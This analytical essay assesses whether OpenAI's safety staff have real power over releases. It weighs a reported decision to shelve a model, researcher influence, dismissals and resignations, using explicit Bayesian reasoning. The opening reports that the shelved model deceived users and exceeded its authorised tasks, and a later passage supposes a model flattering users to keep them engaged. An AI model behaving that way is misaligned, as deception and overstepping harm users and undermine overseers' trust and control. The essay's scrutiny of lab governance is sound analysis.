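In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported problems with deception and staying within authorised tasks.

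The decision is evidence that OpenAI's safety staff have some real power. If they did, we would expect the company to give up its release date when their tests found a fault, and the head of safety to explain why, which is roughly what happened. If they had no power, we would more often see the company launch on schedule and describe the fault somewhere in the system card.

The evidence is weaker because executives had their own reasons to shelve the model. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The timing was also bad, because a safety crisis was unfolding across the industry, as Curi (2026) reported that week in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

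Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that a lab would shelve a model with these faults 90% of the time if its safety staff could stop a launch, and 50% of the time if only executives could. Someone who was 50% confident that the safety staff have that power should be about 64% confident after seeing the lab shelve the model (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)).

If the fault were instead one that customers enjoyed, such as flattery that kept them talking to the model longer, executives acting alone might shelve the model only 10% of the time. A decision to shelve it would then raise the reader's confidence to 90%. Cases where the safe choice is bad for business are therefore the ones to look for.

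An even better test would be a case in which an executive wanted to launch and the head of safety refused, because a veto and a recommendation have the same result when everyone agrees. One shelved model also doesn't show how often safety staff get their way. They might have objected to no other release that year, or to nine others that went ahead anyway.

It isn't clear that the Preparedness Framework played any part. The 2025 version focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, whereas Jain referred to company standards for alignment. If those standards are separate from the framework, the authority to stop a release may come partly from a document that outsiders haven't been looking at.

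OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news about its predecessor. That might have been enough time to correct the faults with more training. Alternatively, the newer model might have been nearly ready in September, in which case OpenAI gave up fairly little by skipping GPT-6.1. How much it gave up matters because even a powerless safety team can win an argument if nobody loses much by agreeing with it.

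### Influence without a veto

Some researchers have influence that isn't set out in any framework, because their employers are afraid of losing them. Curi reported that competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed their pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

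OpenAI's political activities changed in ways some of its researchers wanted. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

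We'd expect changes like these if researchers had real influence, but the changes could also have happened without it. Curi's sources said executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that companies expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. OpenAI's spokesperson credited internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because some of them had criticised that particular group.

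This is not the same as safety staff having authority. An expert in training methods whom three rivals want to hire can credibly threaten to resign, even if they have never worked on safety. Someone who reviews reports of misuse has much less bargaining power. A company can also cancel a donation more easily than a release. Anthropic, for example, had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, according to Rijo, and it needs new models to help pay for them.

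### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed three employees at the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent had limits, but identified the three only as "employees". Their jobs matter here because we could learn nothing about safety staff from the dismissal of three people in finance.

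Even if all three were safety researchers, we could infer little from the dismissals about whether safety staff have authority over releases. A lab whose safety staff could veto any launch would still dismiss people who leaked its secrets. Leaks might be more common at a lab where safety staff lack power, since people whose concerns are ignored inside the company have more reason to go outside it. Executives at such a lab might also be quicker to treat an awkward disclosure as a breach of trust. These two effects make the dismissals only slightly more likely if safety staff lack power.

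We can't say more without knowing what the information was, who received it and whether the three had first raised a concern with managers. The recipient matters legally because SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It offers no similar protection for passing documents to a journalist.

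David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and called its culture broken. He says he led the company's safety reports. Readers couldn't check this against credits like o1's, which have no heading for the system card. If he did lead the reports, he was in a good position to see which test results OpenAI published and what it did about the bad ones.

His resignation is better evidence of how much power safety staff had than the dismissals are. He was in charge of safety reports, and if safety staff had real power, he would probably have used it before resigning. Without any, he would have had to keep describing decisions he couldn't change, and people tend to leave jobs like that. But a powerful employee can also resign after losing one important argument, and a single departure doesn't show what his colleagues thought.

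In a similar case at Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and this time several current employees openly endorsed the concerns. Their support makes it less likely that Coxon was simply an unhappy employee. It also suggests that they didn't expect to lose their jobs for speaking openly. But they would have had less need to complain in public if they had been able to change the practices from inside.

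Robinson's complaint about "culture" is also vague. It could mean that executives ignored test results, colleagues were afraid to disagree, or managers treated people badly for reasons unrelated to safety. Executives ignoring test results would be the clearest sign that safety staff lacked authority over releases. A specific example would help most, such as a result that Robinson wanted to include in a system card and an executive removed.
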